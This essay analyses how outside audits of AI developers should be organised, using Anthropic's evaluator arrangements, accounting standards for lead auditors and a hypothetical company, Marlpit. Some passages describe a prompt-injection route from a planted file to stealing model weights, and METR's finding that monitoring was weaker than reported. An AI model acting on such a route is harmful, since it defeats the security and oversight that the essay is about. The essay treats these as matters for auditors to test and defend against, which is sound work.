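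### Separate evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest current example of a company with several evaluators and no lead. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Such an arrangement can satisfy the White House accord, which doesn't require a lead.

METR has by far the most access. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) details the terms. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Its reasons for withholding the architecture are that evaluators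 also work with competitors, a leak would do a lot of damage, and the information is seldom relevant to risk. If the architecture is relevant, staff can share it with explicit approval.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
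| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee can see, including training and safeguards at work | The same as in tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. The others have less information and weaker rights to publish. In tiers 2 and 3, evaluators can also say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. However, Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains.

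SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a trial review of the February report. Over two months, the trial gave SecureBio the unredacted report, 110 pages of extra material and Anthropic's answers to more than 70 questions. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but quite uncertain. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the trial review. It will consider giving SecureBio wider access once the current review is finished.

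Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

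The auditors' funding differs too. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government money and says neither exists yet. It is also discussing trials of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, and the evaluators would pay for these themselves.

### Who joins the findings?

Anthropic does not seem to have asked any outsider to combine the three evaluators' findings. The sections of its *Risk Report* (2026) cover separate threats, and the reviewers have divided the work the same way. METR has reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio has the one on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators in the third tier, but each would still publish its own analysis.

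If Marlpit were organised like this, the biosecurity reviewer might read that only vetted scientists can use the pharmaceutical version, but not have access to the login records needed to check this. The embedded team could look up those records but might not know that the version explains dangerous work on viruses. An employee who read both reports might make the connection, and could then decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

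Anthropic has had a similar problem. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August report that the filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. It also downgraded a verdict from its February report. An evaluator who tested only the public product could have found the filters working and still missed the gap. To find it, somebody had to ask which groups of users the filters covered. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the problem itself.

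Readers can sometimes combine findings that evaluators publish separately, but redactions make this much harder. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is good practice because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. However, a biosecurity expert outside the company still can't compare that evidence with other findings.

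Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods also make evaluators' results hard to compare. She pointed out, too, that a model's abilities depend on the software around it. If SecureBio tested a model alone and Accenture tested it with a set of tools, their results might differ only because they had tested different systems.

How developers describe outside assessments helps explain why nobody has this job. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three things its member companies want from outsiders: confirming the company's own work, for instance by repeating a test whose result was close to a danger threshold; testing the same claim by a different method; and supplying expertise or staff the company lacks. A company can combine these, but in each case it decides what it needs and when.

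The Forum comes closest to combining findings in what it calls a holistic review, in which outsiders trace the developer's whole argument from evidence to conclusion and look for unstated assumptions. The reviewer might well question "only vetted scientists". But because the review starts from the developer's argument, it would probably miss the trial logins unless the reviewer could also ask for access records. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it, and its report doesn't cover compliance audits.

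The principles that OpenAI itself set for outside assessors have the same starting point. They allow a delay for fixing problems before publication, which would be sensible in Marlpit's case because publishing the weakness at once would reveal the trial logins to anyone who wanted to use the method. But the company can fix only the problems it has recognised. If two assessors each report a minor finding in private, it may fix neither before publication.

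METR's position at Anthropic has some features of a high AI Assurance Level (AAL). Its access is close to the "nearly all internal information" of AAL-3, and Amodei promised that embedded access would be ongoing. But by early December the team had been in place for less than two months, which is less time than even AAL-2 calls for. It also can't normally see model architecture, so it lacks the complete access of AAL-4. The biggest difference is that the AALs describe one audit of a whole company, covering governance, security and safety, and no evaluator at Anthropic has that task.

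It would help if Anthropic let the evaluators exchange confidential drafts and paid one of them for an extra week or two to write about how the findings interact. None of them would have to become the lead. METR's contract separates its six embedded staff from the rest of METR, so any exchange would need explicit permission. The change would still be small compared with everything else Anthropic has agreed to.

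### Objections to embedding, and the replies

Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors would go to staff drinks on Fridays, and that it is difficult to criticise a company whose employees have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the problem existed before METR moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would require METR's staff to withdraw from much of this work.

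METR's published reviews are the best reply. It criticised the evidence on automated research in May and published another fairly harsh review in October. As 春夏冬 reports, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After seeing confidential examples, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested.

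These reviews are good evidence that social ties have not silenced METR so far. They are much weaker evidence about embedding, because Anthropic commissioned the October review before announcing the new access, and the reviewers wrote it without that access. Nobody yet knows whether the six people inside Anthropic will be equally critical after a year of sharing an office. A fair test would compare their reports with those of colleagues who read the same evidence but worked outside the office.

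An auditor's dependence on the company is partly financial. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture, which Anthropic pays as an evaluator, is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't fit that description very well, because it takes Anthropic's fees and relies heavily on its software, although it is large enough to survive without either. Anthropic calls the funding a stopgap and aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

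METR is in a better financial position. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it could survive losing its work at Anthropic. But donors could not replace the access to the company that it would lose.

Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner for being difficult. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". It has much more access now, but it still can't order Anthropic to do anything.

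METR keeps the right to state what access and information it received. If Anthropic began to restrict access, METR could tell the public, and Anthropic would have to explain itself. That would hurt a company that has promised openness, but only if people are paying attention. The same right is the main protection against misuse of redactions. Amodei has said that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

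Embedding METR gave Anthropic more outside scrutiny this autumn than it would otherwise have had, since no government inspector would have taken METR's place. Gyges therefore goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That suspicion would be more reasonable if Anthropic later used METR's presence as an argument against having inspectors at all.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff. Six people working full time for a year would supply 312 person-weeks, 50% more than Marlpit's entire six-month audit. But Anthropic is far larger than Marlpit, and METR has acknowledged gaps in its own expertise, including biological weapons. Hiring more people with the same background would let METR read more transcripts, but it might still need a biologist to see why 40 trial logins matter.

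## The lead auditor's responsibility for specialists' work

A lead firm that signs one report on Marlpit is responsible for everything in it, including virology that nobody at the firm has studied and the connections between findings, such as the one between the 40 trial logins and the pharmaceutical version. Accountants have long had rules for this, because the firm that signs a large company's audit report has often done only part of the work. Most of these rules make the lead firm fully responsible, but one American standard lets it divide responsibility with another firm, provided it tells readers.

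### Sole responsibility

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) covers audits of groups of companies. The lead may bring in other firms, known as component auditors, at any stage, but one partner at the lead firm "remains ultimately responsible" for meeting the standard. That partner must follow the other firms' work closely enough to judge whether their conclusions are appropriate. The audit report must not mention the component auditors unless the law requires it, in which case the report must state that the mention does not diminish the lead's responsibility.

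A separate standard, ISA 620, covers experts in fields other than accounting and auditing, such as virologists, who are not component auditors. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 620* (2011), the New Zealand edition, gives the auditor "sole responsibility" for the opinion, and using an expert does not reduce it. An auditor who has followed the standard and finds the expert's work adequate may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence. The auditor's report can mention the expert only if the law requires it or, when the opinion is modified, if that helps to explain the modification.

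Neither standard quite fits Marlpit's three specialist firms. They are experts in other fields, but they also carry out much of the audit, as component auditors do. Under ISA 620, such heavy involvement is a reason to check an expert's work more thoroughly. The lead can sensibly use both standards, following ISA 600 to supervise the firms and ISA 620 to evaluate their conclusions.

ISA 620 used to imply, but not state, that an auditor could not use an expert who lacked the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains amendments that make the ban explicit in ISA 620, ISAE 3000 and two other standards. For assurance engagements, the ban applies to work that begins on or after 15 December 2026. It will therefore apply if a developer hires an auditor to work under ISAE 3000 in the last two weeks of December to meet the White House accord.

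### Divided responsibility

The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, lets the lead auditor either supervise the other firm under *AS 1201* and keep the whole responsibility, or divide the responsibility under *AS 1206*. According to an alert from CAQ (2024), an American audit industry body, these rules took effect for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024. They were meant to involve lead auditors more in other auditors' work.

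A lead auditor that divides responsibility with another firm must name that firm in its report and state how much of the company the firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets or revenue. In the sample wording, the lead's opinion on the other firm's part is "based solely on the report" of that firm. The other firm must confirm that it is independent and that it followed PCAOB standards. If the lead doubts either, it must do the work itself, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw.

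If another firm has already audited the security of the cloud provider's buildings, Marlpit's lead auditor cannot supervise that work and might divide responsibility for it instead. The lead could name the firm and tell readers that three of the five stored copies of the weights are in those buildings. Giving the firm's share of the audit as a percentage of Marlpit's assets would be useless, because a thief needs only one copy.

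The lead would still have to examine the connections between what the two audits cover. In accounting, AS 1206 requires the lead auditor to make sure somebody tests how the parts of the group combine, including transactions between them. At Marlpit, the equivalent is to check who can log in to the provider's machines from Marlpit's offices, because the firm that audited the buildings may have looked only at doors and guards.

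In an audit for biological misuse, dividing responsibility would be a bad idea, because nobody would be responsible for how the findings about the pharmaceutical version and the trial logins fit together.

### Sustainability and AI management systems

Sustainability assurance is closer to AI auditing because much of its subject matter is not financial. The international standard for it, the IAASB's ISSA 5000, also places overall responsibility on one person. In the AUASB's Australian edition, this engagement leader must be involved enough throughout the engagement to judge whether the important decisions are right. According to an IAASB fact sheet (2025), the standard also covers evidence from a company's value chain (its suppliers and customers), including work by other practitioners. Marlpit's lead needs similar evidence about its cloud provider and the pharmaceutical company.

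The IAASB left ISSA 5000 out of the January amendments because it considered the new standard already consistent with the accountants' ethics code and wanted to keep it stable while the field is still developing.

Certification follows a different set of standards. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under the general standard, a certification body can outsource audit work but stays responsible for it, and it cannot outsource the decision to grant a certificate. Technical experts advise the audit team without acting as auditors, and an auditor accompanies them. ISO 19011, a guide to auditing management systems, recommends that organisations auditing together agree in advance on each one's responsibilities and on the team leader's authority.

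Having an auditor accompany each expert works well when the auditor can follow the conversation. If a virologist and a Marlpit scientist spend an hour discussing cell cultures, an auditor with a background in quality management may learn very little.

### Can a lead answer for work it could not have done?

A supporter of sole responsibility could argue that the lead can check a specialist's competence and challenge the specialist's methods and assumptions. On this view, a lead that is satisfied with both can rely on the result, much as a patient can choose a good surgeon without being able to operate.

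The first premise is that the lead auditor can check a specialist's competence. ISA 620 suggests looking at qualifications, licences, publications and earlier work, and asking people who know the expert. This works for actuaries, who have exams and professional bodies. But nobody issues a licence for judging whether a model would help someone make a virus, and the people who could vouch for a biosecurity firm may well be friends of its staff. Expertise can also be narrower than it looks. In ISA 620's example, an actuary specialises in property insurance but knows little about pensions. An excellent virologist may never have graded an AI model's answers.

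Before hiring the biosecurity firm, Marlpit's lead could test it by having another expert prepare 20 dangerous answers and mix them with harmless ones. If the firm spots all 20, the lead can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of dangerous answers like these. This would weed out a very poor firm, but a mediocre one could still pass. To be equally confident that the firm misses fewer than 5%, the lead would need it to spot all the dangerous answers in a test containing 59 of them.

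The second premise is that a lead can challenge methods it could not have designed. Both the international and the American standards require the lead to know enough about the specialist's field to set objectives and evaluate the results. ISA 620 also suggests asking whether the expert's methods are generally accepted in that field. Many methods in frontier AI are too new to be generally accepted, and a specialist can usually give a plausible answer to a layperson's question.

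Checking work is often easier than doing it, though. The lead can't write questions about viruses, but it can ask how many of the 299 came from Marlpit's own tests, whether anyone tried attached files, and what result would have changed the firm's conclusion. Auditors are good at asking this kind of question. They will still miss problems that only another virologist would think to ask about, so the lead should pay for a few days of a second expert's time.

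Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a competent firm with a sensible method can still be wrong. Suppose one specialist's report in ten is badly wrong. If a lead auditor catches 70% of the bad reports without rejecting any good ones, about 3.2% of the reports they accept will be bad. If another lead catches only 20%, about 8.2% will be bad, which is hardly better than the 10% with no review. Both leads would sign the same opinion, so readers could not tell them apart.

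The argument is therefore convincing where the lead can test a specialist's work against known answers. It is much weaker for a judgement such as whether the internal model might help invent a new kind of weapon. Holding the lead responsible is still useful then, because it gives the lead a reason to hire a second expert or narrow the conclusion.

### Choosing and instructing the specialists

Before Marlpit's 26-week audit starts, the lead asks each specialist firm who will do the work, what experience they have, and what connections they have with Marlpit. Each firm must also confirm in writing that it will cooperate and open its files. Under ISA 600, a lead with serious concerns about another auditor's competence or cooperation must get the evidence without that auditor. Marlpit's lead can't do the virology itself, so it would have to find another firm or drop the claim.

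The lead then sends written instructions. AS 1201 requires these to cover the scope of the work, the risks, and the size of error that matters. A letter to the biosecurity firm might read, "Grade the December agent's answers to 299 dangerous requests. The risk is that a subscriber without laboratory training gets a method that works. Report every answer that gives such a person real help, however small."

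The firm has to write back with the procedures it plans to use. Its plan covers only typed questions, with two graders per answer. The lead notices that nobody will test attached files and adds them in writing. This exchange takes an afternoon. If the lead found the same gap in week 25, it could be left unable to support its conclusion.

### Passing the contract terms down

Marlpit's contract is with the lead, so the specialists are bound only by what the lead puts in their contracts. Some of the defaults are unhelpful. Under ISA 620, for example, an outside expert's working papers belong to the expert unless the two sides agree otherwise. Drawing partly on that standard's checklist, the lead might pass down these terms:

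- Marlpit's confidentiality rules apply to the specialist too.
- The lead can read the specialist's working papers, and the specialist keeps them for five years.
- The lead can show findings to the other specialists, and can quote them in a modified opinion.
- The specialist promptly reports any refusal of access, delay or new conflict of interest.
- The specialist tells the lead anything it believes is relevant, even if nobody asked about it.

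The last term is easy to overlook. It would cover an evaluator who happens to see a password on a whiteboard.

Specialists may hire others. If the evaluation firm pays a freelance engineer to build its test software, AS 1201 would let the lead rely on the firm to help supervise the engineer. The lead would have to evaluate that supervision and keep a record of what the engineer was asked to do. The contract terms also need to bind the engineer. Otherwise he could keep copies of Marlpit's transcripts, or refuse to show anyone how his software counts failures.

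### Protecting secrets during the work

ISA 600 requires management to agree to give auditors all relevant information and unrestricted access to people. But Marlpit doesn't want eight outsiders copying its filter code, and the biosecurity firm shouldn't email working methods for growing viruses to a team of accountants. At Marlpit, the lead can accept limits on how auditors see material, as long as someone who reports to the lead can see it.

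Two evaluators could read the filter code on a Marlpit computer with no internet connection. Only the biosecurity firm and the second expert would read the dangerous answers in full, and the lead would get each rating with a short reason that leaves out the method. The security firm doesn't need the real weights to test whether a thief could take them, because it can try to copy a dummy file of the same size from the same place.

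### Interim reports and shared findings

The lead asks for a short written report every four weeks and a same-day phone call about anything urgent. In the earlier example, the security firm discovered in week nine that support staff could switch any account to the pharmaceutical version. If the firm had saved this for its final report, the lead would have had no time to find out who had used the switch.

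All the specialists can read one register of findings, with dangerous details removed. Each entry gives the finding, the version and dates it applies to, and what it depends on. For each entry, the lead also names another firm that must respond within a week. For the finding about support staff, this would be the biosecurity firm, which knows what the pharmaceutical version can explain. The PCAOB's *AS 1210*, which covers specialists from outside the audit firm, also requires the lead to coordinate these specialists' work with the rest of the team's.

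To keep its view independent, each firm files its own first impressions before it gets access to the register.

### Reviewing the working papers and reconciling the results

How much of a specialist's file the lead should read depends on the risk, the specialist's ability and how closely the lead has already supervised the work. At Marlpit, the lead considers having the second expert regrade 30 of the 299 answers. Even if the expert found no mistakes in those 30, the firm could have misjudged up to about 27 of the 299 answers (9%), at 95% confidence. Regrading all 299 at two minutes each would take only ten hours, so sampling isn't worth it here.

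The lead also gets a written statement from each firm that it followed the instructions, or a list of the exceptions. For example, the biosecurity firm might disclose that one grader fell ill, so only one person graded the last 40 answers. Those grades may still be usable, but the lead should know about the exception before relying on them.

Reconciliation means matching every finding to the claim it supports. ISA 600 requires the lead auditor to check that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones that went into the group's accounts. This requirement is easy to adapt to AI audits. Marlpit's lead would check that the model the evaluators tested is the one in Marlpit's statement.

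Specialists should keep reporting to the lead after they finish their work. ISA 600 requires the lead to ask component auditors about later events that could affect the accounts. If the evaluation firm hears in week 25 about a new way to bypass Marlpit's filter, it should tell the lead before the lead signs.

### Where ordinary security meets AI security

Under the PCAOB's rules, someone with specialised knowledge of information technology is an ordinary member of the audit team, and the special rules for experts don't apply. That makes sense for accounting software, but an information security firm that knows about networks, passwords and staff accounts may not know how to attack an AI agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a file that the model reads (prompt injection). Model evaluation firms have that knowledge.

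The two kinds of security affect each other wherever a model can use an account. Suppose Marlpit's internal model maintains the research computers through an account that can read the weights. The security firm rates the account as acceptable because only approved software uses it. The evaluation firm finds that instructions hidden in a file take control of the model three times in 100, but rates this as minor because its test version had no access to anything valuable. An outsider who got the real model to read 100 such files would have about a 95% chance of controlling it at least once, and could then try to take the weights.

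The lead can prevent this by arranging a handover in both directions.

| Who hands over | What they hand over | What the other firm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Information security firm | Every account, key and data store that a model can reach | The evaluation firm tries to make the model misuse each one |
| Model evaluation firm | Everything it managed to make the model do | The security firm checks what damage this could cause with the model's real permissions |
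| Both | A list of routes that start with a file and end with the weights | The two firms test one complete route together, using dummy weights |

One firm should be responsible for the joint test. The evaluation firm is probably the better choice here because the attack starts with the model. If it started with a stolen password, the security firm would probably be the better choice.

### Conflicts of interest

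The accountants' rules are stricter for auditors than for outside specialists. The PCAOB's *AS 2101* requires the lead to comply with independence rules and to get written statements from the other auditors about their compliance and their relationships with the company. Outside specialists have to be objective, but a connection with the company doesn't necessarily rule them out. Under *AS 1210*, the lead can do extra checks on their work or hire someone else. If a specialist has little objectivity, the lead must evaluate their work as if the company had hired them.

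The difference is justified partly because the lead plans the audit, chooses the specialists and decides what the report says, so the lead's bias could affect every conclusion. A specialist's bias affects fewer conclusions, and the lead may catch it. Specialists are also scarce. Some commenters on the IAASB's amendments wanted it made clear that auditors could still use safeguards against threats to an expert's objectivity, partly because some countries have few experts. The IAASB confirmed that they could.

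An AI audit could adopt the same two levels. The lead auditor would have no investment in Marlpit and do no other paid work for it. A specialist firm could have worked for Marlpit before, if it disclosed this and someone else checked its results. But it could not review its own work. If the evaluation firm had helped build the biology filter, it could not test the filter, whatever safeguards were in place. ISA 620 contains similar guidance on experts who played a significant role in preparing the information under audit.

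This leniency relies on the lead to catch a specialist's bias, which is hardest in the fields the lead understands least. A biosecurity firm that hopes for more work from Marlpit could grade doubtful answers generously, and the accountants would probably not notice. It would be better to make the rules stricter as the work becomes harder to check. The biosecurity firm would then have to meet nearly the same standard as the lead, while a firm that only counts login records could have more connections with Marlpit.

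### When the lead is only a front

Strict rules for lead auditors can be evaded. A firm with too many conflicts of interest to lead an audit could find a respectable firm to sign the report, do nearly all the work itself as a subcontractor, and in effect decide the conclusion.

AS 2101 requires the lead auditor's own firm to take a sufficient part in the audit. To decide whether its part is sufficient, the lead has to consider the importance of the parts it audits itself, how risky they are compared with the rest, and how closely it supervises the other firms. When the lead divides responsibility with other firms, it ordinarily cannot lead if those firms audit more than half of the company's assets or revenue. This limit doesn't apply to firms that the lead supervises.

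If Marlpit's lead supplied two of the eight people, it would do a quarter of the work. That could be enough if the two planned the tests, read the files and changed the specialists' procedures when necessary, but not if they spent six months on committee minutes and then attached three reports they hadn't questioned. An outsider could check by asking the lead's partner which technical finding the opinion most depends on and what would overturn it. A partner who can't answer without consulting the evaluation firm is probably leading the audit in name only.

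In that case it would be more honest for the evaluation firm to lead and hire the governance reviewers, provided it is independent and has people who know how to run an audit. The argument for having a lead doesn't require the lead to be an accounting firm, although that is the usual and convenient assumption.

Rules about who may take part in an audit also need enforcing. *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, by staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes lead auditors that used affiliated firms for a substantial part of an audit although those firms had not registered with the PCAOB.

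### Forming one opinion

As under ISAE 3000, a modified opinion can be qualified, adverse or a disclaimer. The choice depends on what went wrong and whether the problem is pervasive, meaning it undermines the conclusion as a whole.

| | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors found a material failure | Qualified: "Marlpit followed its framework, except that it gave 40 unvetted people access to the pharmaceutical version" | Adverse: "Marlpit did not follow its framework" |
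| The auditors could not get enough evidence | Qualified: "Marlpit followed its framework, except that we could not examine how the March version behaved" | Disclaimer: "We cannot reach a conclusion" |

Specialists may disagree about which of these applies. Suppose the biosecurity firm rates one of the agent's 299 answers as a workable method, but a biologist at the evaluation firm says the method would not work. The lead first checks that both read the same answer from the same version. ISA 620 suggests discussing the matter with another expert, so the lead consults one, who agrees with the biosecurity firm. With that answer counted as a failure, the evaluators can rule out only a failure rate above about 1.6%, instead of 1%, and the lead has to decide whether that breaks Marlpit's promise.

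If the second expert can't decide either, the lead should treat the point as lacking evidence and not settle it with a vote or vague wording. Under AS 1201, audit team members are responsible for raising disagreements they think are significant. The lead makes the final decision, but in an AI audit it should also publish any unresolved disagreement about a severe risk, because readers may weigh the disagreement differently from the lead.

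### When someone refuses access

ISA 600 distinguishes restrictions that management imposes from those outside its control. If the pharmaceutical company won't let the lead examine its staff accounts, Marlpit may be unable to change that. The lead would look for other evidence, such as Marlpit's own login records, and qualify its opinion if that evidence wasn't enough.

If Marlpit itself refuses to hand over the internal model's logs, the rule is stricter. When the lead concludes that management's restrictions would force it to disclaim an opinion, the lead must turn down a new engagement or withdraw from a recurring one. Where the law doesn't allow this, the lead does as much of the audit as it can and then disclaims an opinion.

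Withdrawal protects the auditor's reputation, but it may leave the public worse off than a disclaimer would. If Marlpit's lead auditor quietly resigned, a state attorney general would learn nothing, and Marlpit could hire a less demanding firm. The contract should therefore let the lead announce its withdrawal and say what Marlpit refused to provide. Marlpit might resist this term, so the best time to insist on it is before the work starts.

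### METR's four tests for redactions

The lead auditor has seen the evidence behind a redaction in the published report, unlike evidence to which access was refused. But readers need to know whether the missing passage matters.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how a reviewer can tell them. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. It gave METR the unredacted report, and METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

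1. Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does the reviewer agree with the company's stated reason?
3. Balance: is the redaction a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does the missing text bear on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

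Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the five redactions and public safety for the fifth. METR broadly accepted these reasons, although one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth. It thought that publishing any of the passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Even so, Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

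These are good tests, but the fourth is too narrow. It covers only the reviewer's disagreements, so a secret passage that persuaded the reviewer to agree could pass. METR addressed this by separately stating how much the redacted text had influenced its conclusions. Marlpit's lead should make that part of the test.

The tests also apply only to what the company removed from the report, and Anthropic gave METR other information that was never in it. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed its ratings. For example, it had found a significant problem with the evidence on whether training encouraged the model to seek power, but it reduced the rating to minor after Anthropic told it more about how the company had scanned its training environments. The scan had failed for 4% of them, but a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than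 the rest. METR did not assess whether each fact it learned privately belonged in the public report, but it marked where private answers had affected its views, so readers at least know which ratings they can't fully check.

Anthropic could also veto the publication of METR's review and redact sensitive information from it. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. In future, METR wants companies to be able to make redactions but not to have a general veto. Marlpit's lead should insist on the same terms from the start, because a company that can block unfavourable reports controls which reports the public sees.

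METR wrote two reviews because Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. In its summary, METR (2026) recommends the review of the original version. This is a good habit for any lead auditor, because if Marlpit corrects its statement during the audit, readers should be able to see what it claimed before anyone checked.

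Suppose Marlpit asks its lead to remove three facts from the published report: a method for growing a virus, the exact filter threshold, and the number of trial logins. The first passes all four tests easily. The second probably passes too, because the threshold could help an attacker and most readers don't need it. Marlpit calls the third a security matter, but it has already closed the 40 accounts, and those accounts are the reason for the qualified opinion. The lead should refuse to remove that number. If the contract gives Marlpit the last word, the lead should state in the report that Marlpit removed a material fact and that the lead disagreed.

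## What research has found about audits divided between firms

The rules for lead auditors are based on the assumption that clear instructions and close supervision will get reliable work out of other firms. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on audits of multinational companies, where a lead in one country depends on firms in several others. This research is fairly young, and Downey and Westermann still called it nascent in *Challenging Global Group Audits* (2021), a study based on a survey and interviews of American audit leads. There is much less evidence about audits of AI.

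### Five ways for coordination to fail

Coordination fails when people who depend on each other's work can't predict what the others will do. The usual signs are delay, misunderstanding, poor synchronisation and ineffective communication, according to *Coordination and Communication Challenges in Global Group Audits* (Downey and Bedard, 2019). Coordination could fail in at least five ways in an audit like Marlpit's.

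| Failure | How it could happen at Marlpit |
|---|---|
| Gap between remits | The evaluation and biosecurity firms each assume that the other is testing attached files |
| Duplicated work | Both firms grade the same 299 answers, and nobody looks at the March version |
| Unclear instructions | The lead asks for a test of "the December agent", but Marlpit released two builds that month |
| Findings that never reach the lead | The security firm leaves the 40 trial logins out of its summary because it thinks they are minor |
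| Reliance without review | The lead copies an "acceptable" rating into its report without asking what the rating depends on |

Duplicated work mostly wastes money, and a lead may want some of it as a check. Any of the other four problems could result in a false statement in the report.

A firm can also understand its instructions but ignore them. Downey and Bedard cite a Canadian firm that used a materiality threshold four times the one set by the lead, because of what it called local conditions.

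Accountants sometimes have to rely on work they haven't fully reviewed. A foreign firm typically sends the lead a summary of its work and conclusions because it can't legally share the underlying papers. China, for example, prohibits firms from taking audit working papers out of the country. Marlpit's lead should rarely have this problem, since its contracts give it access to the specialists' papers.

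### What audit leads say goes wrong

Downey and Bedard collected 147 accounts of real audits from managers at several of the Big Four, the four largest accounting networks. Each account concerned one part of a multinational company that a foreign firm in the same network had audited. In 74 cases coordination had caused significant trouble, and in 73 it had not. The managers described these problems in the 74 troubled cases:

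| Problem | Share of troubled cases |
|---|---|
| The other firm finished its work late | 58.1% |
| Documentation or open questions were unclear | 52.7% |
| The firms communicated badly about strategy and updates | 52.7% |
| News of exceptions or other significant matters came late | 41.9% |
| The work did not always follow the instructions | 31.1% |
| The firms assessed risks differently | 12.2% |
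| Someone later discovered information that affected the whole audit | 6.8% |

The last figure is reassuringly low, but a manager can't report a problem that nobody ever discovered.

The researchers then compared three ways of preventing trouble. A lead can use people who know the work and each other, script the work in advance so that the firms need to talk less, or keep talking throughout. Only the first was associated with fewer troubled audits overall. The foreign firm had no new staff on its team in 75% of the smooth audits and 54% of the troubled ones. The lead's managers or partners had visited the foreign office in about 58% of the audits in both groups.

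Scripting helped in some circumstances. For groups with many component auditors and local legal audits, more scripting cut the predicted chance of trouble from 82% to 45%. For simpler groups, the chance was higher with more scripting (49%) than with less (18%). Scripting also did less for large listed clients than for small ones. (These percentages are not rates for audits in general, because the researchers deliberately made about half of their sample troubled cases.)

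In this study, the same manager chose the audit, judged whether it had gone badly and rated the other firm's knowledge. A manager who remembers an audit as going badly may well underrate the other firm's knowledge. The study also measures trouble between firms rather than wrong audit opinions.

Marlpit's lead can still take a useful warning from it. When the managers described their audits in their own words, they focused more on communication than on the other team's knowledge, although knowledge seemed to matter more. If the biosecurity firm replaces its virologist in week ten with someone who has never graded an AI model's answers, a report every four weeks won't make up for the lost experience. The lead could require its agreement before any firm changes key staff.

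### How much of the work other firms do

Since 2017, the lead auditor of an American listed company has had to disclose whether other firms took part in the audit and what share of the hours they worked. *The use and characteristics of component auditors* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) used the earliest of these disclosures to study 3,675 companies. Lead auditors had used foreign firms for 37.6% of these companies. On average, those audits involved 3.7 foreign firms, which together worked 18.3% of the hours.

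The researchers measured audit quality mainly by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. About 5.6% of the companies restated their accounts. Companies whose auditors used foreign firms were not significantly more likely to restate, and the number of foreign firms didn't seem to matter either.

The share of the work done by foreign firms did matter. When their share of the audit hours was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th, a restatement was 54% more likely, the reporting delay was 18% longer and fees were 9% higher. The 54% is a relative increase, so if 56 in 1,000 companies restated at the lower share, about 86 would at the higher one.

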